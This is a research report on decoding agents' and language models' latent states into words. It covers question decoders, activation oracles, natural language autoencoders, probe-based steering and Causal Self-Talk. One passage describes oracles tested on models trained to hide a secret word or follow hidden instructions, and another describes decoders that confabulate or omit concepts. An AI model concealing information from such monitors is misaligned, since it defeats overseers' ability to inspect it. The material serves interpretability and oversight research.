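The decoder turns each word of the question into 32 numbers and runs them through an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to get one vector $e(q)$ for the whole question $q$. A second LSTM works out the answer. Its memory starts as a copy of the agent's latent state $m_t$, and it receives $e(q)$ at each of 12 steps:

$$u_0 = m_t, \qquad u_{k+1} = \mathrm{LSTM}(u_k, e(q)), \qquad P(a \mid m_t, q) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(F(u_{12})\big).$$

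Here $F$ is a small network that gives a score to every word in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, which the environment supplies, and the gradient stops at $m_t$. The decoder receives no other observations of the room, so it can do better than guessing only by using the latent state.

The room was L-shaped and held 2 to 20 objects, depending on the task, placed at random in each episode. The agent earned a point for visiting each object, and once it had visited them all, the points became available again. Episodes lasted 30 seconds, or 900 steps. Das and colleagues scored the decoder's answer only at the last step, when the object asked about could be out of view.

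Das and colleagues compared several agents. The agent they call LSTM learned from the reward alone. Two others also learned to predict future observations, using methods from the earlier work on position decoders. CPC|Action (CPC in the table) distinguishes the true future from random alternatives, and SimCore generates the future image. A question-only agent received blank images, so its score measures how well the decoder can answer using only the wording of the question and the most common answers. For the last agent, they let the decoder's gradient flow into the agent, which trained it to remember what the questions ask about.

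The table gives the accuracies in percent. The last column, calculated for this report from the rounded scores, is the share of the gap between the question-only score and 100% that SimCore closed.

| Question | Question only | LSTM | CPC | SimCore | Gradient flowing | SimCore's share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the (colour) object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 | 71% |
| What colour is the (shape)? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 | 79% |
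| Is there a (shape)? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 | 24% |
| How many (shape) are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 | 20% |
| How many (colour) objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 | 43% |
| Are there the same number of both? (colours and shapes, two templates) | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 50, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 | 14%, 10% |
| What is the (colour) object near the (shape)? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 | 27% |
| What colour is the (shape) near the (shape)? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 | 55% |

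All the agents that could see learned to explore well and visited every object more than once. Even so, the decoder did no better than chance at naming an object's shape from the LSTM agent's latent state. The reward never depended on remembering what an object looked like, and the agent apparently did not keep that information in a form the decoder could use. When the decoder's gradient also trained the agent, the score was 96%, which shows that the question is easy for an agent trained to answer it.

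In the table, the LSTM agent is nine points below the question-only baseline on existence questions and level with it on several others, although Das and colleagues write that all agents beat this baseline. The agent trained on the questions scored below SimCore on existence questions, so it is not a true upper limit. Das and colleagues suggest that it had to trade off the different questions and the exploration task against each other.

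The LSTM and CPC|Action agents, which failed on the other questions, did somewhat better on counting. They beat the baseline by 10 to 15 points, and CPC|Action did as well as SimCore on counting shapes. This may be because their latent states reflect how crowded the room is, which would help the decoder guess a number without identifying any object.

### What a score of 72% means

SimCore scored 72% on both shape and existence questions, but the recovery measure differs greatly between them. With the question-only score in place of the majority class, this measure estimates how often the decoder gets the answer from the latent state, assuming it otherwise guesses as well as the question-only agent. It is 0.68/0.96, or about 0.71, for shapes and 0.09/0.37, or about 0.24, for existence. The existence figure is also much less certain, because SimCore's score is only nine points above the question-only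 score and each score has a margin of three or four points.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the decoder could recognise 71% of the objects in the room, it could answer "yes" for those and "no" for everything else, and be right about every absent shape and 71% of the present ones. The question-only score suggests that the answer was "yes" at most 63% of the time, so this strategy should score at least 82%. The rooms for existence questions may have held more objects, or it may be harder for the decoder to search a latent state for a shape than to look up the shape that goes with a colour. Share of headroom corrects for lucky guesses, but not for differences in difficulty between tasks.

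The scores also depend on the decoder. With SimCore, accuracy rose as Das and colleagues increased the number of decoding steps from 1 to 12, then fell with further steps. With the LSTM agent, no number of steps raised the accuracy above chance. The decoder is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two agents.

CPC|Action is a less clear case because a different decoder, which drew the room from above, did better with this agent than with the LSTM agent. CPC|Action's latent state therefore contained more information about the room's layout, even though the question decoder could not name the objects in the room. Das and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the random alternatives, and none brought the answers above chance.

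Das and colleagues also tested whether the decoder had merely memorised combinations of colour and shape. They removed some pairs from its training questions, so that it never saw "table" as the answer for a blue object, though it saw blue cars and green tables. On the missing pairs, the decoder for SimCore was somewhat less accurate than on the training pairs, but well above chance, so it had evidently learned to read shapes in a way that carried over to new colours. They call this circumstantial evidence that the agent also represents colour and shape separately. That caution is appropriate because the test varied only the decoder's training.

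SimCore also performed best in a second environment, a rectangular room in DeepMind Lab with six objects. The LSTM and CPC|Action agents did worse and scored about the same. Das and colleagues kept the same settings for this environment, so the ranking does not depend on tuning for one room.

One paper describes the space of possible questions as essentially open-ended, but its decoder was trained only on a handful of templates with one-word answers. It could not answer "What is under the bed?" A decoder that writes sentences avoids some of these limits, but its output is harder to label and score.

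### From one word to a sentence

A sentence decoder produces its text one word at a time. The probability of a description $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid m_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}, m_t),$$

so each word depends on the latent state and on the words already written. Training requires many latent states, each with a sentence that describes the world at that moment.

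In a simulator, a script can write the sentences. In *Language is Power*, Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2019) built such a script for ViZDoom, a research version of the first-person shooter Doom. It divided the screen into patches, counted the objects in each and described the result in words. It switched at random among ten sentence generators, so the same scene could get different descriptions. Descriptions of cluttered scenes averaged more than 250 words.

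Schwartz and colleagues instead gave this text to their agents as input, in place of images. These agents generally earned more reward than agents that received images. *PARL* (2025) does something similar for language models that play simple games. In Blackjack, its script turns the numbers 10, 6, 4 and 7 into a sentence saying that the player has 20 and the dealer shows a 7. The paper calls this state decoding, but the script translates the true state of the game and doesn't read the agent's latent state, so the sentence would be just as accurate if the agent ignored it. An experimenter could train a decoder, in the sense used for Das and colleagues' agents, by running the same script beside an agent that sees only images and pairing each sentence with the agent's latent state at that moment.

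Real robots have no complete record of the scene for a script to describe, so Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Act with Intent*, had a vision-language model write the sentences. For each stretch of about 1.6 seconds in a robot demonstration, the model received the current image, the instruction, a summary of the movements and the video. It reasoned briefly, then wrote one sentence of 30 to 50 tokens about what the movement achieved. The researchers prompted it to state only changes that were visible or strongly implied, but no person checked every sentence, so its mistakes could become labels.

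Lee and colleagues used internal vectors from this labelling model to train the robot policy, which learned by imitation instead of reward. With one policy, success on a simulated benchmark rose from 64.3% to 84.7%. This is useful for robotics, but the policy resembles the version of Das and colleagues' agent in which the gradient flowed from the decoder into the agent. If a decoder later reads the purpose of a movement from such a policy, that information may have come from the labels.

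Scoring sentences is harder than scoring single words because many sentences can be correct. A common automatic score, BLEU-2, compares the output with a reference sentence. Let $p_1$ be the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and $p_2$ the share of its pairs of adjacent words that do. Then

$$\text{BLEU-2} = \text{BP}\cdot\sqrt{p_1 p_2},$$

where BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the red cube is behind the blue chair". The output "the blue cube is behind the red chair" contains all the same words and five of its seven word pairs match, so it scores 0.85, although both colours are wrong. The output "the blue chair stands in front of the red cube" is true but scores only 0.52.

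A language model can act as the judge instead and recognise the second sentence as a paraphrase, but it may also give a description a higher score for being well written. In a simulated room, a better method is to split each description into separate claims (there is a cube, it is red, it is behind the chair) and check each one against the simulator. The two resulting scores are the share of claims that are true and the share of the important facts that the description mentions. Both are needed because a decoder that writes only "there is a room" gets a perfect score for truth while leaving out nearly all the important facts.

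### The fluent decoder problem

The most serious risk comes from the training objective, which trains the decoder to predict how often each word is correct given the latent state. If the agent has forgotten the colour of the chair, and 60% of the chairs in the training rooms were blue, the decoder will write "blue". A single-word decoder would at least output a probability of 0.6 for "blue". The sentence "there is a blue chair by the window" does not show which details came from the agent and which came from the training data.

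Longer descriptions are more likely to contain an error. If a description contains six independent details and each is right 80% of the time, all six will be right in only about a quarter of descriptions. Readers may still trust the whole description because the details they can check are correct.

One remedy, modelled on the question-only agent, is to train the same sentence decoder on blank or shuffled latent states and score it claim by claim. If this decoder gets chair colours right 60% of the time and the real one 62%, almost all of the real decoder's success with chair colours comes from its training data, even if its descriptions score well overall.

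### Language models that read other language models

Since 2024, most work on decoding in words has used language models as decoders and other language models as their subjects. Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which the decoder learns from triplets of an activation (the latent state), a question and an answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another language model writes the questions and answers, along with the instructions that produce the activations. For example, the subject might be told to talk like a pirate. The decoder then receives the activations from the subject's conversation and is asked how the assistant speaks.

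Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. Each oracle is a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains the question and several placeholder tokens, and the activations enter at the placeholders. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own internal vector at a placeholder and $v_i$ the subject's activation, the oracle continues its computation with

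$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The division gives every activation the same length relative to $h_i$, so the oracle can accept vectors from different layers without retuning. It also prevents the oracle from using any information in the activation's length.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. This task needs no labelling because any text already contains the answers. Adding it improved most results even when Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, and training on the full million gave better results still.

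Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep a secret. In one test, the subject model gave hints about a word it had been trained never to say, and the oracle had to name the word from activations alone. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also used the model's internals. On a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks. Still, most answers on the word test were wrong, and they warn that the oracle often guesses because it was not trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this as a central problem, since the oracle answers in plain text with no indication of certainty.

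An oracle's failure to mention something does not prove that the subject lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when they are present.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise a more basic objection. They gave an ordinary language model questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, along with the subject's original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 as both subject and decoder, this text-only model averaged 64% over six kinds of question, the same as the LatentQA decoder. With a different model, Ministral, it averaged 68% and the decoder averaged 61%.

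The likely explanation is that the decoder recovers the text from the activations and answers from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate network to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary language model that saw only the reconstruction got 82% of the currency questions right, while the LatentQA decoder got 79%. On questions about athletes' positions, the language model got 58% and the decoder 66%, so recovering the text this way doesn't explain all of the decoder's correct answers.

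In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the subject and the decoder different knowledge, and the decoder's answers often reflected its own. The chess decoder that works out threats from a copied board has the same problem, but a language model brings far more knowledge of its own. A decoder for a household agent might report a kettle simply because it recognised a kitchen.

Some evidence survives the objection. Li and colleagues devised a test in which the subject model learns invented facts about fictional people and then receives only a person's name. The name doesn't contain the answer, and the decoder has never learned the facts. LatentQA decoders did little better than chance on this test. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, and their open-source oracles named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the untrained model. With Claude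 Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The gain over the untrained model must come from the activations, but the scores are low, and the tool answers just as fluently when it is wrong.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which uses no questions or answers. One copy of the subject model turns an activation into text, and another copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Training uses no human labels for the text, so nothing forces its claims to be true. A false detail can even help the reconstruction if it reliably appears with some activations and not others.

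In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method's explanations identified the true account of an activation in all 320 comparisons when the rivals described other activations. When the rivals were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, they identified the true account only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training made explanations more useful for predicting what the model would do, but also added more unsupported details. Chen therefore scores usefulness, support for the claims and writing quality separately. A modified training method kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

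### A chess engine with a commentator

The results for LatentQA, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders all come from language models. The closest counterpart for a game-playing agent is LLAMIA, which Harini, Singh and colleagues built around the chess engine Lc0 in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026). They froze the engine and took 1,024 numbers from the second-to-last of its 15 layers. A small network turned these into 32 vectors, which a 14-billion-weight language model received alongside ordinary words. The researchers first trained the small network so that the language model would name the engine's top move. They then used reinforcement learning to train both the small network and the language model on six tasks, including explaining moves and commenting on whole games.

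The language model also received a text summary of the engine's top moves and evaluations, so its commentary did not depend on the latent state alone. Harini and colleagues trained several versions to separate the contributions. The commentary scores come from a language model acting as judge, and the scores for explaining moves are BLEU-2 multiplied by 100.

| What the language model received | Explaining moves | Commentary |
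|---|---|---|
| No engine | 16.1 | 0.13 |
| 32 vectors from a raw-board encoder | 23.1 | 0.29 |
| Text summary from the engine | 33.2 | 0.40 |
| Text summary and latent state | 45.8 | 0.75 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, since both versions had the same training and text. Shuffling the latent vectors lowered the scores towards those of the text-only version, so the vectors helped because of what they contained. However, the text listed only the leading moves, and a summary with the engine's probability for every legal move might have closed part of the gap.

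Better commentary is still weak evidence about what the engine represents. Training rewarded resemblance to human commentary, and a language model with access to the engine's evaluation can supply a conventional reason for a good move. It could write that a knight move "prepares an attack on the king" even if the engine preferred the move for some other reason. To test such a claim, an experimenter would need to compare it with the engine's expected continuation and run the same check on commentary written without the latent state.

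Harini and colleagues also asked 12 strong players to compare commentaries. The players preferred the version with the latent state in 72% of 180 judgments, and it led by more on insight (1.7 points) than on accuracy (1.1 points). In a repeat with the Go engine KataGo, the researchers tested how well the system predicted human moves, but they did not generate commentary.

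## Whether the agent acts on what is decoded

A probe's output can be correct without giving the reason for the agent's action. Suppose a probe places the red cube behind the agent on the left, and the agent turns left. The weakest claim is that the cube's position can be read from the latent state. A stronger claim is that the agent's behaviour agrees with the readout, since it turns towards the decoded position. The strongest is that the agent would have turned right if its latent state had represented the cube on the right.

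A probe can be accurate and predict an agent's behaviour even if the agent does not act on the information the probe reads. For example, a latent state could hold two copies of a cube's position, with the policy using one and the probe reading the other. The probe would always report the correct position and the agent would always walk there, but changing the copy that the probe reads would not change the agent's behaviour.

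Roy and colleagues define a measure for each of the two stronger claims. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour is consistent with what the decoder reports. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour would follow a new report if someone changed the report from $z$ to $z'$. For a decoder that names a room, simple versions of the two are

$$P(\text{agent goes to } r \mid z = r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{agent goes to } r' \mid \mathrm{do}(z = r')),$$

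where "do" means that the experimenter sets the report by hand. An ordinary probe always fails the causal test, because nothing in the agent depends on the probe's output. The experimenter can still change the latent state that the probe reads, and there are two standard ways to do that.

### Pushing and erasing

For a linear probe with weights $w$, the smallest change to the latent state that raises the reading by $\delta$ is

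$$\Delta m = \frac{\delta\, w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The experimenter adds $\Delta m$ and lets the rest of the network compute the action. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes an early test of this kind on a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters changed its latent state at every layer so that it would represent a piece as the other colour or as absent. They then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board or the original one.

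Erasing removes the fact without putting another value in its place. With $\hat w$ the probe's direction scaled to length 1 and $\bar m$ the average latent state, the edited state is

$$m' = m - \big(\hat w^\top (m - \bar m)\big)\,\hat w ,$$

so the probe gives the same reading for every state. If the agent relied on the cube's position, it should now search the room. Erasing one direction is often not enough, because other numbers in the latent state may be correlated with the fact, and a new probe can read it from them. A method called INLP therefore trains and removes one probe after another, while LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use in a single calculation. Unchanged behaviour afterwards means either that the agent ignores the fact or that it stores the fact nonlinearly.

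A change in behaviour after an edit is also ambiguous, because any edit may damage the network. One control is to push the network by the same amount in a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, pushed three language models towards "unknown" to make them decline questions they could not answer. On questions where the model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, refusals rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction. They matched the pushes by how much each changed the models' predictions on unrelated text, which is fairer than matching their length when a network is more sensitive in some directions than others. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), one trained push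 raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

Researchers should also predict which change an edit will cause. The hidden-automaton experiment counted only the actions that the automaton's rule predicted, whereas Zhang counted any change in IRIS's predictions. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also compares each edit with one aimed at the wrong target. It requires an edit to a recurrent world model to start the intended sequence of future states, because an edit that changes only the next readout may soon fade.

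Finally, the edited state should stay within the normal range. A large enough push produces numbers that never occur in ordinary running, and the network's response to them may tell us little about how it normally works. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, avoid extreme values by copying them from another recorded state:

$$\Delta m = \big(\hat w^\top m_{\text{source}} - \hat w^\top m_{\text{base}}\big)\,\hat w .$$

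For the red cube, the base might be a moment when the cube is on the left, and the source a moment when it is on the right. The copied value really occurs, but its combination with the rest of the latent state may not, because the rest can still contain evidence that the cube is on the left.

### Why a good probe direction can be a poor one to push along

A probe's weights are chosen to predict the fact, and part of that job is cancelling errors. Suppose the latent state has two numbers, $m_1 = x + n$ and $m_2 = 0.1n$, where $x$ is the cube's position in metres and $n$ is an unrelated disturbance, such as an effect of the lighting. The best linear probe is

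$$\hat x = m_1 - 10\,m_2 ,$$

which cancels the disturbance and is exactly right. To raise its reading by one metre, the smallest push adds about 0.01 to $m_1$ and subtracts about 0.1 from $m_2$. If the policy uses only $m_1$, it will respond as though the cube had moved by one centimetre. An experimenter might conclude that the agent ignores the cube, when in fact the policy depends on it completely.

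When the cube really moves one metre, $m_1$ rises by 1 and $m_2$ stays the same. The right direction to push along is therefore $(1, 0)$, although the probe's is $(1, -10)$. Sadeghi and Becker use a formula from brain imaging that recovers the first from the second by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the latent states. If $x$ and $n$ are independent with variance 1,

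$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a yes-or-no fact, the corresponding direction is the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average latent state when the fact is true minus the average when it is false. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between the best probe and the mean difference,

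$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that takes full account of the covariance, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They tested directions for whether a statement is true and whether a review is positive. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, pushing worked best closer to the mean difference than probing did. For truth, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect at the same level of disturbance. For positive reviews it did about as well as the mean difference, so a probe direction is not always a poor choice.

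Emneby and colleagues identify a related problem with ordinary least squares. Take a direction along which the latent state has variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the fact, and let these directions be the principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another. With $n$ training examples, the ridge probe's weight along the direction is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the weight on a direction is $c/\sigma^2$, which can be very large when the latent state hardly varies in that direction, even if the covariance $c$ is tiny. A probe can then put most of its weight on numbers that the network doesn't use. The ridge penalty limits this by keeping the divisor above $\lambda/n$.

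They tested this on a small transformer and on the language model Llama-2-7B. The transformer reads symbols from a process with three hidden states, and must track a belief state over those states to predict the next symbol. They probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. In both networks, they compared directions found by least squares and ridge regression with one learned directly from the outcomes of edits. The last column gives the squared difference between the network's output after an edit and the output it should have produced.

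| Network | Direction | Decoding error | Error after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | Learned from edits | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Learned from edits | 0.69 | 6.4 |

In the small transformer, least squares decoded the belief state about 40 times more accurately than ridge, but edits along its directions barely changed the output. On Llama, the least-squares edit did not change the error at all. Testing the probes on held-out data revealed the problem on Llama, where the least-squares error rose to 0.38 while ridge stayed at 0.28, but not on the small transformer, where least squares still decoded ten times better than ridge on new sequences.

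The ridge probes worked partly because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that made the edits work best. They used the same data for the final scores, so those scores are slightly inflated. The best penalty was 0.1 for the small transformer and 10,000 for Llama, so one value can't be assumed to suit every model. Zhang had fixed it at 1 for IRIS, where editing the ball's position had a tiny effect. That could mean that IRIS hardly uses the ball's position, or that the probe's direction was poor.

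Another remedy is to restrict the probe to directions known to affect the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that this improved steering substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Robot policies can need a further correction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the probe predicts a physical outcome from the robot's planned movements, which a part of the network called the action head computes from the latent state. Because the probe's weights apply to movements, the experimenter has to use the action head's derivatives to convert them into a direction for steering the latent state.

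### Similar probe scores, different success

Agents with equally readable states can perform very differently, so readability is not enough for good behaviour. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* shows this by adding training tasks to LeWorldModel, the world model of Maes and colleagues. One variant also learns to infer which action led from one latent state to the next. DA-LeWM, the method the paper proposes, adds a second task, predicting a demonstrator's action from the current state and the goal. The "all tasks" variant also predicts stand-ins for reward and value, though because of a coding error their targets did not describe the block as intended.

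All the models plan in the same way. The planner predicts where each of 300 candidate action sequences would lead, keeps the 30 whose final latent state $\hat z_H$ is closest to the latent state $z_g$ of the goal image, and draws new candidates similar to those. It repeats this 30 times, always minimising

$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g\rVert^2 .$$

The table shows results on the block-pushing task PushT after one pass through the training data. The last column gives the rank correlation, over random plans, between this distance and the true distance to the goal.

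| Model | Success | State $R^2$ | Action $R^2$ | Goal-action $R^2$ | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 49.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| With action task | 64.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| With all tasks | 71.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| DA-LeWM | 92.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Collapsed control | 2.0% | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 |

Among the first four models, no probe score differs by more than 0.03, while success rates range from 49% to 93%. The fifth model was trained without the term that keeps latent states spread out, so the planner rated almost every plan equally good. The probes easily detected this failure.

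A linear probe does not detect the difference between the other models because it can rescale each number in the latent state, while the planner's distance cannot. Suppose a latent state stores the block's position at normal scale and the agent's own position at ten times that scale. One plan leaves the block and the agent each 1 cm from their targets, for a squared distance of $1 + 100 = 101$. Another leaves the agent exactly on target and the block 5 cm away, for a squared distance of 25. The planner chooses the second plan, even if the task is only about the block. A linear probe can still recover both positions perfectly by dividing the agent's by ten.

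The rank agreement supports this explanation only in part. It rises from 0.28 to 0.42 with the action task, but DA-LeWM has almost the same agreement and succeeds 29 percentage points more often. Among the last 30 candidates of each search, agreement was near zero for every model. Each model was also trained only once, so some of the gap could be due to chance. The gap largely disappeared with more training, as DA-LeWM reached 98.7% after ten passes through the data, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel.

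An earlier study, *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022), found that probes can predict reinforcement learning performance well. The researchers wanted a quick way to compare image encoders trained without rewards. Testing one encoder by reinforcement learning took 8 to 12 hours per run, and results varied so much that they needed many runs. A probe took about ten minutes. Using nine Atari games, they trained two linear probes on each frozen encoder. One predicted whether the current frame came with a reward, and the other predicted which action an expert agent would take.

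Zhang and colleagues then trained agents for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, keeping the encoder frozen and training only the layers that estimate the value of each action. Across nine training setups, the reward probe's F1 score ranged from 52.7 to 70.3 out of 100, and the agents' average game scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.96, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The setups ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 calculated from the published table. The action probe's results correlated less strongly with game scores. They report correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for two ways of averaging the game scores.

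The two findings are compatible, partly because the Atari encoders differed much more in quality. Their reward scores spanned almost 18 points, while the PushT scores were nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues warn that a probe cannot rank methods when its task is so easy that they all do about equally well. Even among their encoders, small differences in reward score did not reliably predict game scores. One encoder with a reward score of 67.7 led to a game score of 0.83, while another with 69.0 led to only 0.58. The PushT probes also separate a very bad model from the rest if the collapsed model is included.

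The agents also used the latent state differently. In Atari, new layers learned to extract what they needed from the frozen encoder, much as a probe does. The PushT planner applied a fixed distance measure to the latent state, so it could not learn to ignore irrelevant numbers. A probe measures what trained layers can extract, so it should predict performance better when the agent also reads the latent state through trained layers. The fact being decoded matters too. Predicting an immediate reward is close to estimating future reward, which the new Atari layers had to learn, whereas knowing the block's position is only part of what a good plan requires.

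Neither result shows that an agent acts on the decoded fact. A better encoder may make rewards easier to decode and also improve play for some other reason. In that case, changing the direction that the reward probe reads would not affect play.

### Making the agent depend on its own report

Pushing and erasing test an agent after training. In 2022 Roy and colleagues instead changed the training so that the agent's behaviour would follow the decoder's report. They called the method Causal Self-Talk, or CST, and began with five requirements for any system that explains an agent:

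- It should be grounded, meaning that it uses terms people understand.
- It should be flexible enough to give explanations in many forms, such as categories or sentences.
- It should interfere as little as possible with the agent's training and performance.
- It should scale to networks of any size.
- It should be faithful, ideally in the causal sense.

They argue that existing methods each fail at least one of these requirements. Saliency maps offer only one form of explanation. Analysing a network by hand can be faithful, but it takes too many hours to scale. Building labelled concepts into the agent makes the explanation faithful by design, but requires restructuring the agent. An ordinary decoder meets the first four requirements but not faithfulness.

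The obvious repair is to feed the decoder's output back into the agent. If $z_t$ is the message the decoder produces from the latent state $m_t$, the next latent state becomes

$$m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_t).$$

The message can now affect the action, but the agent can earn just as much reward by ignoring it, because the message is computed from the memory $m_t$, which $f$ already receives. If the decoder samples the message from its predicted probabilities, the message is also less reliable than $m_t$.

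CST removes this redundancy by sometimes resetting the memory. It replaces $m_t$ with the latent state from an earlier step $t'$ of the same episode and keeps the current message:

$$m_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_{t'}).$$

The agent's memory now lacks everything it learned between $t'$ and $t$, except what the message contains. The agent has to use the message to recover that information, and the decoder has to produce useful messages.

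Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to do this. In CST-RL the agent really continues from the reset memory, and the usual reward teaches it to use the message. The other two variants simulate resets on recordings of past play. CST-MR, for memory reconstruction, trains the agent to rebuild the latent state it would have had without the reset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MR} = \big\lVert m_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')} - m_{t+1}\big\rVert^2 .$$

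CST-PD, for policy distillation, trains it to choose the same actions as it would have without the reset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PD} = \sum_{\Delta t > 0}\gamma(\Delta t)\, D_{KL}\!\left(\pi_{t+\Delta t}\,\big\|\,\pi_{t+\Delta t}^{(t\leftarrow t')}\right),$$

where $\gamma(\Delta t)$ sets how much each later step counts. CST-PD leaves the agent free to rebuild only the part of its memory that affects its actions. Both variants avoid the extra play that CST-RL needs.

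### DaxDucks

The test environment was a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Every outer room contained an identical duck tagged with one of four made-up words, "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent started each trial in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." To read a duck's tag, it had to enter the room and look at the duck. Touching any duck ended the trial, and touching the right one earned a reward.

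Between trials, the tags had a 10% probability of being shuffled. An agent that remembered them could walk straight to the right room instead of searching for it. An episode lasted 5,000 steps and covered many trials, so memory was useful. All the agents compared, with and without CST, ended up earning similarly high rewards.

The decoder's messages were either one-hot, giving a room for each of the four tags, or a sentence giving only the room for the tag in the current instruction, such as "The dax is in the red room." The decoder learned both forms from simulator labels. In every experiment, Roy and colleagues reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode, so the message had to contain everything the agent needed to remember. For CST-RL, they did this with a probability of 3% at each step.

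Correlational faithfulness was measured as the probability that the decoder, when the agent was in the central room, gave to the room the agent visited next. Whether the duck was really there made no difference, so if the agent went to the wrong room and the decoder had named that room, the two agreed. Causal faithfulness was measured by inserting a message at the start of each trial that placed the instructed tag in a random room, then counting how often the agent went to that room next.

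With one-hot messages, the CST agents had about the same correlational faithfulness as agents with ordinary decoders, but all three CST variants had much higher causal faithfulness. The ordinary decoder had no causal faithfulness, as expected, and feeding the message back without resets raised it barely above chance. A decoder's reports can therefore agree with behaviour while having almost no influence on it. These results are averages over 5 to 10 training runs for each method.

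Sentence messages gave weaker results than one-hot messages. CST-RL still made the agent's behaviour follow the message strongly and CST-PD did so moderately, but CST-MR either disrupted learning or had no effect. Roy and colleagues suggest that one-hot messages worked better because they cover all four tags, whereas an agent with a sentence message keeps information about only one tag after a reset.

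The causal test shows only that the agent follows the message when it has no other memory to go on. Training always reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode, so the experimenters also had to reset it whenever they changed a message. In normal use, the agent could act on its intact memory and ignore the message. A stricter test would change the message but leave the memory alone, so that the two conflict. The agent might reasonably rely on its memory in that case. The message would then be a good backup but weaker evidence of why the agent acted.

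People can also use the same mechanism to control the agent. Roy and colleagues shuffled the tags on every trial, so remembering them was useless, and then inserted a message with the correct locations. They compared the resulting reward with what the agent earned when the tags were always shuffled and when they were never shuffled. CST agents could use the inserted information to find the right duck, and CST-RL did so most effectively. This steers the agent more directly than pushing a latent state along a probe's direction, because the person edits a statement such as "the dax is in the red room" and doesn't need to know how the network stores it.

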